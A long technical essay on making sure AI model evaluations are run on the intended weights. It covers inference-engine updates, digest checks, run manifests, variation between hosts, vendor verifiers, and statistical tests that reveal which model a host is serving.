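Ollama went from version 0.40.13 to 0.40.17 between 29 October and 21 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). Some of the changes could alter an evaluation. Before 0.40.14, for example, a script that used Ollama's OpenAI-compatible interface without specifying a temperature got a temperature of 1.0. From 0.40.14, it gets the default packaged with the model. Before 0.40.17, Ollama in some cases ignored requests for a model not to think before answering. It now selects the lowest level of reasoning that the model supports.

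Larger changes to the engine can break a model's output. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) announced that version 0.30 would use llama.cpp to run more GGUF models. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *Nemotron3 super 120Gb on ollama v0.30.x-v0.31.2 is broken* then found that responses from Nemotron 3 Super stopped partway through. The user blamed the server's parser and reported 20 successes in 20 tests after returning to version 0.24.0. This is one person's diagnosis, but an evaluation harness could easily mark such incomplete answers as wrong.

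An engine may also update itself. tspi.at's *Ollama models not loading after update (dual RTX 3060)* (2025) gives a Windows firewall rule that stops Ollama's desktop app from going online to fetch updates. It warns that blocking by domain name would also prevent model downloads, so an evaluator using that method would need to download everything first.

Upgrades can also change how models are stored. The newsletter *ollama quietly changed how your mac runs models* tells Mac users to expect a storage migration when they first launch an upgraded version. Nothing shows that this was the migration in the Tantular case, but the same precaution would help with both. After installing the engine, the evaluator should start it and load every model once before comparing the digests with the approved ones.

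### Asking the server what it has loaded

According to tspi.at, Ollama's command for showing a model opens only the file's header and tokenizer, and Ollama loads the weights when it receives a request to generate text or chat. An evaluator should therefore send a short throwaway prompt before querying the server.

Ollama lists installed models separately from models in memory. The list of models in memory, documented in Ollama's *List running models*, includes a digest for each entry. If a tag now points to a new package but the old one is still in memory, the two lists could show different digests, so it makes sense to save both lists.

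The digest in Ollama's list of running models identifies the package that Ollama loaded. It isn't a fresh hash of the computer's memory, and the evaluator is relying on Ollama to report it correctly. In Ollama's documentation, the example model gemma3 has the same digest in the installed and running lists, but its size is 3.3 GB in the installed list and 6.6 GB in the running one, presumably because the larger figure includes working memory.

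### When to accept a response

Call the approved digest a, the reading before a response b, and the reading after it c. The outcome for that response is then:

| Readings | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| b and c both equal a | Match |
| Neither b nor c equals a | Mismatch |
| Only one of them equals a | Unknown |
| Either reading is missing | Unknown |

If only one reading equals the approved digest, the file changed between the two readings, and they don't show which version Ollama used for the request. If both match, evaluators still have to assume that nobody swapped the file and restored it between the readings. For accidental changes, that assumption is safe when the readings are seconds apart but much weaker when they are hours apart.

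A check fails closed if it blocks a response whenever it can't confirm a match. It fails open if it lets the response through when the digest is missing or the query crashes. Evaluations that make a claim about specific weights should fail closed, so that mismatches and unknowns stay out of the main result. The harness should still save both, under separate labels.

Evaluators can easily write a check that fails open by mistake. Suppose a harness stores an empty value whenever it can't read a digest, then tests whether the approved and observed values are equal. If somebody forgot to fill in the approved digest and the server query also failed, the harness would compare two empty values and report a match. It should first test that both values exist and have all 64 digits.

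The evaluator should write the exclusion rule before seeing any scores. After grading, Yadav excluded a batch of 61 answers attributed to a different version of the model Muse Spark. The paper discloses this, and the exclusion may well have been correct. But recording the version with each answer would have shown, before grading, whether the batch came from a different version.

An evaluator can also resend a prompt whose response was excluded, provided the decision depends only on the digest and not on whether the answer was correct. If too many responses are missing at the end, the evaluator should mark the run incomplete instead of giving it a normal score. How to analyze the excluded responses depends on why they are missing.

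### Keeping a run manifest

All this information needs to be in one place. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends a run manifest, a machine-readable record of the conditions that produced a result. It is different from a model package's manifest, which only lists files. Verma divides the record into four layers:

| Layer | Examples of what it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Model and tokenizer revisions, hashes of the chat template and prompts, dataset revision, question IDs |
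| Software and hardware | Engine version, container digest, graphics driver, type and number of GPUs |
| Execution | Numerical precision, quantization, cache settings, temperature, maximum answer length |
| Evaluation | Answer extractor, scoring rule, exclusions, method for calculating uncertainty |

Verma's experiments show why the lower layers matter. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08 percent on GSM8K when the engine stopped each answer after eight tokens, and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. Within a single engine, changing only the attention backend (the routine that calculates how tokens relate to one another) altered the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. A run manifest that recorded only the model digest would be identical before and after either change.

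The evaluator creates the record before launching the model and completes it afterwards with hashes of the outputs and scores. Verma warns that a record reconstructed later can miss the condition that changed the result. The Tantular project had a similar problem in an earlier run, when its harness recorded the code version at the end and discarded the flag showing whether the code contained uncommitted edits.

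Verma also proposes an automatic validation rule for continuous integration, the system of tests that a software team runs whenever its code changes. The run fails if a required field is missing, if a revision is a movable name such as "main", if a hash doesn't correspond to a saved file, or if the scorer has no version. This prevents anyone from publishing a result first and adding the revision later.

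The rule alone would not have caught the Tantular error, because a manifest with a full, valid digest from the start of the run could pass all four tests even though most of the responses came from another file. The validator should also require two readings for each response and compare both with the approved digest. Verma's book presents its schema as an illustration and doesn't supply a working validator, so each team has to build and test its own. The sample record also uses shortened hashes, which a real record should give in full.

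A complete run manifest lets other people repeat a run under the same conditions, but they won't necessarily get the same text. For exact replay, Verma recommends a larger bundle that adds the prompts and outputs, the order and grouping of requests, the state of the cache, the random states and a copy of the software environment. Most evaluations don't need the larger bundle, but it is useful when the claim concerns exact outputs or when the team is trying to find out why two runs differ.

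### Judge models and other scorers

Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge. If the judge changes partway through, the scores can shift even though every response came from the approved weights. A judge that runs locally should go through the same seven steps as the tested model, with its own digest readings before and after each judgment. Verma recommends recording the judge's revision, prompt and decoding settings, and how the harness orders the answers it shows the judge.

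The grading instructions can matter as much as the judge's weights, so naming the judge model does not fully describe how answers were graded. Yadav had GPT-5.5 grade the same 1,540 answers about long conversations twice. It accepted 78.25 percent when it saw only a reference answer and 90.91 percent when it could also check the original conversation. Yadav argues that the second method is fairer because reference answers can be incomplete, although no human graders have confirmed this.

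Yadav also found that one repeat run was graded with the wrong instructions because of a dataset label error. The published figures come from a corrected regrade. Comparing a hash of the finished judge prompt with an approved value could have exposed the error before grading began.

Simple scoring programs also need a version number. Verma applied three rules for finding the final number to the same saved answers from Qwen3-8B, and the scores ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent.

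A hosted judge is harder to verify because the evaluator can't read its weight digest. Yadav acknowledges that requesting the same model name doesn't guarantee the same weights or backend. Applying a fail-closed rule to every component would therefore exclude every answer graded by a hosted judge. The approved identity should state in advance which parts must match and which can remain unknown. The study can then make a claim about the tested weights, with the caveat that the judge's identity was not verified.

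Evaluators can limit the damage from an unnoticed change in the judge by grading the answers from all the models in random order, so that the change doesn't affect only the model graded last. To detect a change, they can submit a fixed set of answers at the beginning and end of grading and check whether the judgments differ more than they do in immediate repeats. If they save all the answers, they can also grade them again with another judge.

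### What local checks cannot prove

A matching file hash shows what was on the disk when the program read it, but doesn't prove that the model in memory had the same values. A faulty engine could load the file incorrectly, or malicious software could alter the weights afterwards. Fogel and colleagues' signature verifier has the same limit.

The bytes in memory may legitimately differ from those in the file, because engines can rearrange the weights, divide them among several GPUs or convert them to another number format. To check the memory by hashing it, the evaluator would need an approved memory hash for that exact engine and hardware.

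Test prompts provide some independent evidence. Ghifiardi and Rachman found that the Tantular Cyber model and the general Tantular release gave byte-identical outputs under the same fixed settings, and concluded that the two have the same weights. This is plausible, but comparing the weight digests would be more direct, since a handful of prompts can miss a small edit like Tanveer's.

Local checks also can't prove that the evaluator reported honestly. Someone who controls the machine can run one model and write another model's digest in the log. Yadav explains that hashes and signatures can reveal changes to a trusted release, but can't stop a dishonest person from inventing a run, using known answers or choosing only the favorable results. Signing the log would identify who made the claim and make later edits detectable, but a signature on a false log would still be valid.

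The best remedy is for somebody else to run the same files and get compatible results. An outside observer could also control the machine during the original run. If neither is possible, the report should state whose word the reader is relying on. Yadav does this for two additional models he ran through other companies' software, describing their provenance as attested by the owner and not independently observed.

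### Whether to check every response

Verma describes the overhead of recording a run's conditions as negligible, unlike that of measures that restrict how the engine works, such as turning off the cache. That is probably right for reading a digest from the server, but not for rehashing a large file each time.

Qwen3 8B took a median of 12.9 seconds per response in the Tantular experiments. Its four-bit file is about 5 GB, so hashing it would take about five seconds at one gigabyte per second. Hashing the file before and after every response would add about ten seconds each time, or about 2.8 hours over 1,000 requests. If a digest query takes ten milliseconds, two queries per response would add only 20 seconds to the whole run. The hashing speed and query time are assumptions, but the difference is large enough that other values would rarely change which check to use.

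A sensible compromise is to hash the files in full at the start and end of the evaluation, and to query the server before and after each response. The queries would detect a tag that moves to another package, as in the Tantular case. They could miss a change to the bytes of an existing blob, since its name and the manifest would stay the same. The final hash would detect that change if it persisted, but not when it happened.

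Even quick identity queries can slow some tests too much. If a model answers a multiple-choice question in 50 milliseconds, two 10-millisecond queries per question add 40 percent to the time. The harness can instead send requests in blocks and query only between blocks. If the file changed once, the evaluator would be unsure which file produced the answers in at most one block, and can choose a block size small enough to rerun.

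Adding a check at the end of the run provides most of the protection because it reveals lasting changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Checking each response also lets the evaluator keep the responses produced before a change. In a run of 1,000 requests, if the file changes before request 961, the evaluator can keep 960 responses and repeat only 40. An early change leaves much less to keep. If it happens before request 41, the evaluator must repeat 960 requests, which is hardly better than starting again. Checking each response is therefore worth more in longer and more expensive runs.

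For a test that takes ten minutes to repeat, checks at the start and end are enough if the evaluator discards the whole run after any change. Evaluators have little reason to omit the per-response readings when a run lasts days or when others will rely on a safety result. Two full digests take 128 characters, so storing them for a million responses requires about 128 megabytes of uncompressed text.

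## How much do hosts of the same open-weight model differ?

An evaluator who buys access from a host can't hash the weight files or freeze the engine, because both are on the host's machines. The host chooses the numerical precision, the engine version, the chat template, and the maximum prompt and answer lengths. It also decides how to handle requests for more or less reasoning, and it can spread requests over servers with different setups. The customer usually sees a model name, a price and some advertised limits.

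Some hosts sell several versions of one model. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) therefore compares endpoints instead of hosts, and defines an endpoint by its provider, model, product version, precision, decoding method and region. A product name such as "Turbo" or "Fast" may be the customer's only clue that a version runs at lower precision.

Even a host's limit on response length can change a benchmark result, because answers that are cut off may be marked wrong. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks on many models, found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, needs a limit above 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond. Hosts such as Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras had lower limits, so Epoch excluded them from that test.

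### The gpt-oss-120b comparison of August 2025

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts, tested gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a math competition with 30 problems. It ran the competition 32 times on each host and requested high reasoning effort. Willison (2025) published the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* on 15 August and added a new set on 20 August, after some hosts had made repairs.

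| Host | Median on 15 August (%) | Median on 20 August (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras, Nebius Base, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3 |

Azure's median run solved 24 problems before the repair and 28 after it. Amazon's median fell by one problem, which could be chance. Small differences may also not show up in medians on such a short test, so the six hosts in the top row weren't necessarily equal.

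Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort. Every request ran at the default, medium, instead of the setting the evaluators had asked for, without any error message.

CompactifAI sells compressed models and advertised that they "retain original accuracy". Willison thinks the compression helps explain the score of 36.7. That seems likely, although the chart can't separate the effect of compression from other faults in the same setup.

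These scores cover a few days in August 2025. Two hosts improved within a week, so the table is no guide to which host to use now.

### Measurements from 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, a regular comparison of hosts, on 4 August 2026. The company runs the official weights on its own hardware at the precision the developer recommends, and publishes the commands it used. It then runs the same three tests on this reference and on each host: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 questions about long documents. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, a language model grades the last two. A host's index is the average of its three scores, each as a percentage of the reference's score on the same test.

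For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22 percent on tool calling, compared with 37 percent for the reference. That is 59 percent of the reference score. A host that scored this low on tool calling but matched the reference on the other two tests would still have an index of about 86, so evaluators who need tool calls should look at the separate tool-calling score.

Artificial Analysis traces the low tool scores to differences in how hosts parse and format tool calls. Some hosts also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested reasoning level. Azure had a similar fault a year earlier. With GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, strict output limits cut answers off mid-reasoning, and the hosts with the strictest limits scored half the reference or less on Humanity's Last Exam. The lowest-scoring hosts of both models returned roughly half as many output tokens as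 the reference. Evaluators can check for this warning sign themselves because hosts normally report token counts for billing.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores varied much less between hosts. Most hosts scored about the same as the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. How much hosts differ therefore depends heavily on the model.

Artificial Analysis treats a host as matching the reference if its score falls within the reference's 95 percent confidence interval. A worse host can therefore pass if the interval is wide. The long-document test has only 25 questions. Version 1.1 of the index, released in November 2026, narrowed its intervals.

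The index also covers only capabilities. A host's copy could preserve tool calling and reasoning but refuse fewer harmful requests, as happened with several of the quantized copies that Kadadekar tested.

Gao and colleagues also measured gpt-oss-120b at 19 endpoints. The six they classed as FP8 (an eight-bit format) or "Turbo" scored an average of nine points lower on AIME 2025 than the thirteen they classed as BF16. But the paper is weak evidence for the size of any precision effect. It gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points in its introduction and 9.5 in its results table. Its scores run from 41.5 to 51.0, about half of what most hosts achieved in Artificial Analysis's test at high reasoning effort. BF16 is also an odd choice of reference. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains that OpenAI released most of the model's weights (its "mixture-of-experts" layers) only in MXFP4,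 a four-bit format, so a BF16 copy is itself a conversion.

Price doesn't help much in choosing a faithful host. Artificial Analysis lists 15 hosts for gpt-oss-120b, and the cost of a benchmark task varies among them by a factor of up to 10.5. A LessWrong post, *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your …* (2026), reports that in the listings for Llama 3.3 70B, the most expensive endpoint ran at eight bits, a cheaper one at the original sixteen, and the cheapest at eight.

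### Failed requests that look like wrong answers

Some of the gap between hosts comes from serving problems rather than the quality of the model's answers. Epoch tested five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with everything else held constant and four runs each. Several hosts rejected requests because they had received too many. Others returned empty or cut-off replies, or applied a lower length limit than they advertised. A few requests timed out after ten minutes.

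If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch scored it as a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model that would answer 80 percent of questions correctly scores about 72 percent if its host never returns a usable reply to a random 10 percent of them. Epoch chose the rule to measure the hosts. For its public benchmark results, it normally clears the errors before reporting a score.

Small score differences on this benchmark mean little. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but with only 198 questions, the differences weren't statistically significant. Repeated runs of one implementation varied by about as much.

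Epoch found that hosts ran GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than they ran the older Qwen3. This is awkward for evaluators, who want to test a model soon after its release, when hosts are still finding bugs. OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform, and Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

Li and colleagues include a host's speed and reliability in their "service object". They studied how such failures reach the customer, using requests and test calls from the last three months of 2025. Some hosts returned an empty reply or an error message with status code 200, the code for success. A harness that checks only the status code would pass the error message to the grader as the model's answer.

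In a safety test, counting empty replies and error messages as refusals makes the model look safer. If a model complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests, and the host returns an empty reply to a random tenth of the requests, the harness will record about 27 compliant answers. A harness should therefore exclude empty replies and error messages from the count of refusals.

Li and colleagues also found that hosts' listed prices were mostly close to the developer's own, while context limits, speed and error handling varied much more. Less than 0.3 percent of responses were slow at some hosts, compared with nearly 5 percent at others. Slow responses could also count as wrong answers in an evaluation with a time limit. Several models became faster between the first and last week of measurement, so measurements of a host can go out of date within months.

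Several of the authors work on AI Ping, a QingCheng.AI service that routes requests between hosts, and the data came from that service. They disclose this as a potential conflict of interest. The potential conflict matters most for their claims about the benefits of routing, such as a 37.8 percent saving on Qwen3-32B. Outsiders can't check much of the study because the request logs are private and the paper gives neither the cutoff for a slow response nor the number of requests behind each type of error. The study doesn't compare answer quality, and its authors avoid claiming that the hosts ran identical checkpoints.

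### Moonshot's tests for Kimi hosts

Developers have a reason to check hosts, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI built a test suite after users reported strange benchmark scores for its Kimi models. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these scores came from wrong generation settings, so Moonshot began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode on its own service. But Moonshot still found widespread differences between its service and other hosts.

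The resulting Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, has six tests.

| Test | Faults it is meant to reveal | Score of Moonshot's service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-verification | Settings such as temperature that the host doesn't enforce | None (pass or fail) |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, 32 runs | Cache bugs and quantization damage in long answers | 98.4 |
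| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Its calls are the baseline |
| SWE-Bench | Faults in long programming tasks | None given |

A host must pass the pre-verification before it goes on to the benchmarks. The whole procedure took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot has published all the tests except SWE-Bench, which depends on a separate sandbox. It also works with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix faults in the engines, and it gives hosts access to new models before release so they can test their setups. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of hosts, but its announcement lists scores only for its own service.

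The tool-call test sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot's service has already answered. A true positive (TP) is a conversation in which both services call a tool. If only the host does, it is a false positive (FP), and if only Moonshot's service does, it is a false negative (FN). The agreement score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose there are 900 true positives, 50 false positives and 100 false negatives. Precision is the share of the host's 950 calls that agree with Moonshot's, which is 94.7 percent. Recall is the share of Moonshot's 1,000 calls that the host also made, which is 90 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 1,800 / 1,950, or 0.923.

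F1 depends only on the decision to call a tool, so a host could call the wrong tool in all 900 shared cases and still score 0.923. A separate measure, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose arguments fit the declared format, but arguments that fit the format can still be wrong.

The two measures can diverge widely. After repairs to its prompt template, the vLLM setup for Kimi K2 had an F1 of 0.836, but only 76 percent of its calls were valid. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which adapts the test for a general evaluation toolkit, gives a rough pass mark of 0.73 for F1. The setup would pass by that standard, even though almost a quarter of its calls were unusable. The comparison is loose because EvalScope's 2,000 conversations are for K2 Thinking, a different version of the model.

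Even two services from the same company can differ slightly, so perfect agreement between hosts isn't a realistic target. In results that vLLM published, Moonshot's standard service made 1,286 tool calls over 4,000 requests and its "Turbo" service made 1,301.

Close agreement does not prove that a host has the same weights either. A quantized or slightly retrained copy could call tools in nearly all the same conversations. A host with identical weights can also differ from Moonshot's service if it lacks the safeguards that service adds around the model. The test therefore compares two complete services, and statistical tests of model identity need a different design.

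Moonshot has a commercial interest in the result, since it competes with the hosts it tests and uses its own service as the standard. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) offers the verifier as a way to choose a host, then promotes the official Kimi service, citing an Andon Labs evaluation that it says found the service much better at tool calls. The faults Moonshot describes are real, and anybody can run the published tests. But a reference that an outside party runs from the released weights, as in Artificial Analysis's index, is more neutral and excludes the developer's private additions.

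### OpenAI's checks for gpt-oss

OpenAI's guide covers gpt-oss features that hosts often have to build specially. OpenAI trained the models on its own conversation format, harmony, so a host must convert every request into that format. The models can also call a tool in the middle of their reasoning. To continue properly, they need that reasoning in their input along with the tool's output, so the host has to return the reasoning and the evaluator's script has to send it back. If the script drops it, the evaluator may mistake the script's error for a fault in the host.

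OpenAI has a short compatibility test that checks whether the model calls the right tool and whether the host's replies have the right structure. A working host should produce no invalid requests and score over 90 percent on two measures, pass@k and pass^k. With k attempts at each task, pass@k counts a task as passed if at least one attempt succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. If every attempt has a 95 percent chance of success and k is five, pass@k will be almost 100 percent but pass^k only about 77 percent. A wide gap between the two scores suggests an intermittent fault.

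OpenAI describes this as a smoke test, which can catch major faults but doesn't guarantee accuracy. For more assurance, it recommends running AIME with 16 attempts per problem, GPQA with 8 and HealthBench with 1, then comparing the scores with its published ones. If the scores are similar and the tool test passes, OpenAI considers the implementation "likely" correct. As with Moonshot's suite, passing is evidence that the service works, but it doesn't identify the weight files.

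### Routers and pinned hosts

Sending requests through a router adds another source of variation. Higton and colleagues measured it on a common social science task, using eight open-weight models to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology. They sent each sentence through OpenRouter 100 times at temperature zero. Depending on the model, 26 to 92 percent of sentences got the same label every time. The same task was perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

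The low figures rule out an exact repeat of the study through the router, but they don't mean that most labels were unstable. If each response had an independent 1 percent chance of a different label, only about 37 percent of sentences would get 100 identical labels.

Higton and colleagues found that, for five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within individual hosts. An evaluator could avoid the differences between hosts by pinning (instructing the router to use one named host), but for those five models this would typically leave more than half of the variance.

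Pinning still matters because a router doesn't pick hosts at random. It may skip a host that is down or change the order in which it tries hosts, so a large sample won't necessarily average out the differences between them. The LessWrong post describes logs from a blogger, nostalgebraist, who ran QwQ-32B on GPQA through OpenRouter. With the same configuration, OpenRouter sent 90 percent of one run's requests to Nebius and 10 percent to DeepInfra, but sent 15 percent of another run's requests to Nebius and 85 percent to DeepInfra. If the model scored 60 percent on Nebius and 50 percent on DeepInfra, the two runs would score 59 and 51.5 percent. A researcher who changed the prompt between the runs could mistake the 7.5-point difference for an effect of the prompt.

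Differences between hosts have undermined a published safety result. Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that some models' written reasoning was hard to read. In April 2026, nostalgebraist revisited the finding and found that both legibility and the model's ability varied drastically between hosts, even hosts that appeared to use the same eight-bit precision. Jose accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated his results and that the paper didn't support some of its conclusions. Some researchers set a minimum precision in the router, but that would not have prevented the problem here.

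The table shows how far pinning goes.

| Source of variation | After pinning a host |
| --- | --- |
| The company that answers | Fixed, if the router may not fall back on another host |
| The version the company sells, such as "Base" or "Turbo" | Fixed only if the request specifies it |
| Weights, engine, template and limits | The host can still change them |
| Differences between the host's own servers | Remain |
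| The router's translation of the request | Remains unless the evaluator contacts the host directly |

The last row can matter a good deal. Epoch found that the requested reasoning effort didn't reach Amazon Bedrock correctly through OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Pinning Bedrock would have made the error consistent without removing it. A direct connection avoids the router but requires a separate account, and perhaps a different interface, for each host.

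The LessWrong post calls pinning the best available practice for people who use outside hosts, but acknowledges that it can't guarantee the same model each time. Some hosts promise more than others. Cerebras, for example, says it serves the original models "without modification", but customers can't directly confirm this. Higton and colleagues recommend keeping the raw responses and the fullest available metadata, which at least lets researchers see afterwards which host answered each request.

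Evaluators can also protect a comparison by alternating requests from the two conditions instead of running one after the other. A change at the host then affects both about equally, although the absolute scores may still be wrong. If the absolute scores matter, or if the claim concerns rare or safety-related behavior, it is safer to rent a GPU and load the approved files on it than to use a hosted model, because the evaluator then controls the engine and can read the files' digests.

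## Can outputs or metadata reveal which model a host is serving?

Evaluators can't always rent a GPU and load the approved files themselves. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is too large for most people to run, so they need a host. They then have to infer the model's identity from the text the host returns, the host's metadata, and token probabilities if the host supplies them.

Benchmark scores and vendor test suites can show that a service works well, but another model may score about the same. When Zhang and colleagues audited resellers of closed models, the responses from one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. When they ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9 percent on GPQA, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.6 percent. The difference was obvious only on the harder AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini scored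 14.4 percent.

### Comparing two sets of responses

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample test. The evaluator runs the released weights locally and collects several responses to each prompt, then sends the same prompts to the host with the same settings. The null hypothesis is that both sets of responses come from the same distribution. The test uses random sampling at temperature 1 because greedy decoding reveals only the most likely token at each step, and two models can agree on that token while giving different probabilities to the others.

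The test needs a measure of how similar two responses are, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues used a simple one based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If each word is a token, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" match at two of three positions. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which they define as a squared distance:

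MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here k is the kernel, y and y′ are two reference responses to the same prompt, z and z′ are two of the host's responses to it, and E is an average. Suppose two reference responses match at 12 percent of positions on average, two host responses at 14 percent, and a reference response and a host response at 11 percent. The MMD is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.04. If the distributions were identical, the three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

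The MMD estimate is rarely zero, even for two samples from the same model. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance. The evaluator pools the responses to each prompt, shuffles them into two new groups, recalculates the MMD and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 8 of the 1,000 shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.008.

A kernel that counts only exact duplicates could detect any difference given enough samples, but long responses almost never repeat, so a small sample may contain no duplicates. The Hamming kernel also counts partial matches, but it compares each position separately. If one model writes AA or BB with equal probability and another writes AB or BA with equal probability, both letters are equally common at each position, so the MMD is zero even though the models never write the same response.

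Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability of detecting a real difference. They used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages as prompts, sampled ten responses of up to 50 tokens for each, and set the false alarm rate at 5 percent. Median power was 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. The test also detected a model fine-tuned for one pass over 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were not. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit copies.

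"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine hosts. The tests flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints were flagged: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon, two of four at Groq, one of four at Fireworks and one of two at Replicate. None of the 13 endpoints at Azure, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale were. Each test had a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent, so chance alone can't plausibly explain 11 flagged endpoints.

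When a test flags a host, the result doesn't show what caused the difference. Perplexity's responses were less varied than the reference's, which either a lower temperature or a change to the weights could cause. The size of the difference doesn't identify the cause either. The MMD between outputs from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and outputs from Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

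A pass is also limited evidence, because all of Together's endpoints passed even though it had disclosed that it used quantization. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and says that Together didn't see the results before publication.

### Why partial substitution is hard to find

A host can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it does this at random for a fraction r of requests. For the Hamming kernel, an average response can be summarized by how often each token appears at each position. Call this set of frequencies μ for the approved model and ν for the substitute. The host's average is then

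(1 − r)μ + rν,

and its difference from the approved model is

(1 − r)μ + rν − μ = r(ν − μ).

The MMD is the squared length of this difference, so it equals r² times the value for full substitution. With 10 percent substitution, it is only 1 percent of that value.

Chance variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of responses when the two distributions are nearly the same. To detect a signal that is 100 times smaller, the evaluator therefore needs about 100 times as many responses. If 250 responses are enough to detect full substitution, the approximate requirements are:

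| Share of requests substituted | MMD relative to full substitution | Responses needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 250 |
| 50% | 25% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 6.25% | 4,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 25,000 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 100,000 |

Collecting more responses may not cost much. At the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues tested, 250 responses to the Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14, so 25,000 would cost about $14. But the evaluator would also have to generate 25,000 reference responses, and the host would have more time to change something or notice the repeated prompts.

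Cai and colleagues found the same weakness when they mixed responses from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with responses from eight-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20 percent of the responses, the test's power fell to about 5 percent, no better than its false-alarm rate. For a smaller model, power stayed below 20 percent even when every response came from the eight-bit copy. That is hard to reconcile with the median power of 77.4 percent, although the median also covers watermarks and four-bit copies. An evaluator should measure the test's power on the particular model and suspected change before relying on a pass.

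A partial substitution that is hard to detect also has less effect on an average score. If the substitute scores 20 points lower than the approved model, replacing 10 percent of responses lowers the average by two points. The effect on measurements of rare behavior can be much more serious. If the approved model never gives instructions for a certain weapon and the substitute gives them half the time, replacing 10 percent of responses will lead the evaluator to record a 5 percent failure rate for the approved model.

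### Other output tests

Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish the text outputs of four models from those of their eight-bit quantized copies, using 10,000 training samples from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, where guessing would give 50. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98 percent for unrelated models and 80 percent for larger and smaller models from one series, so the method can detect a swap to an unrelated or different-sized model but not to a quantized copy.

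Asking the model to identify itself was no better. Models often gave the right family and developer, but fewer than 5 percent of questions about parameter count or quantization got a reliable answer. A host can also add a system prompt telling the model to claim another identity.

Evaluators also can't verify the model just by checking that the host's greedy outputs match their own. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, outputs from several hosts never exactly matched the local ones over 100 prompts. Differences in engines and hardware can cause mismatches even when the weights are identical, so requiring exact matches would wrongly flag honest hosts.

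Benchmark scores can fail to reveal that a host has substituted a different version of a model. An eight-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while the original scored 78.17 percent. On GPQA, the copy scored higher than the original, 33.21 percent to 29.55 percent. A dishonest host could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

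Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to tokens, provide a much stronger signal because they reflect small changes to the weights that may not alter the chosen token. The evaluator runs the approved model on the same text and compares its log-probabilities with the host's. However, when Cai and colleagues ran the same model with different engine versions and on different GPUs, the values varied, especially in the first few tokens. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much honest deployments differ before setting a threshold.

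Hosts also decide how many log-probabilities to release. In March 2025, DeepSeek's service returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, Vertex AI for the top five and Together for a single token, and Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Cai and colleagues conclude that checking log-probabilities is the best software method available, but that no software method works reliably against a determined host.

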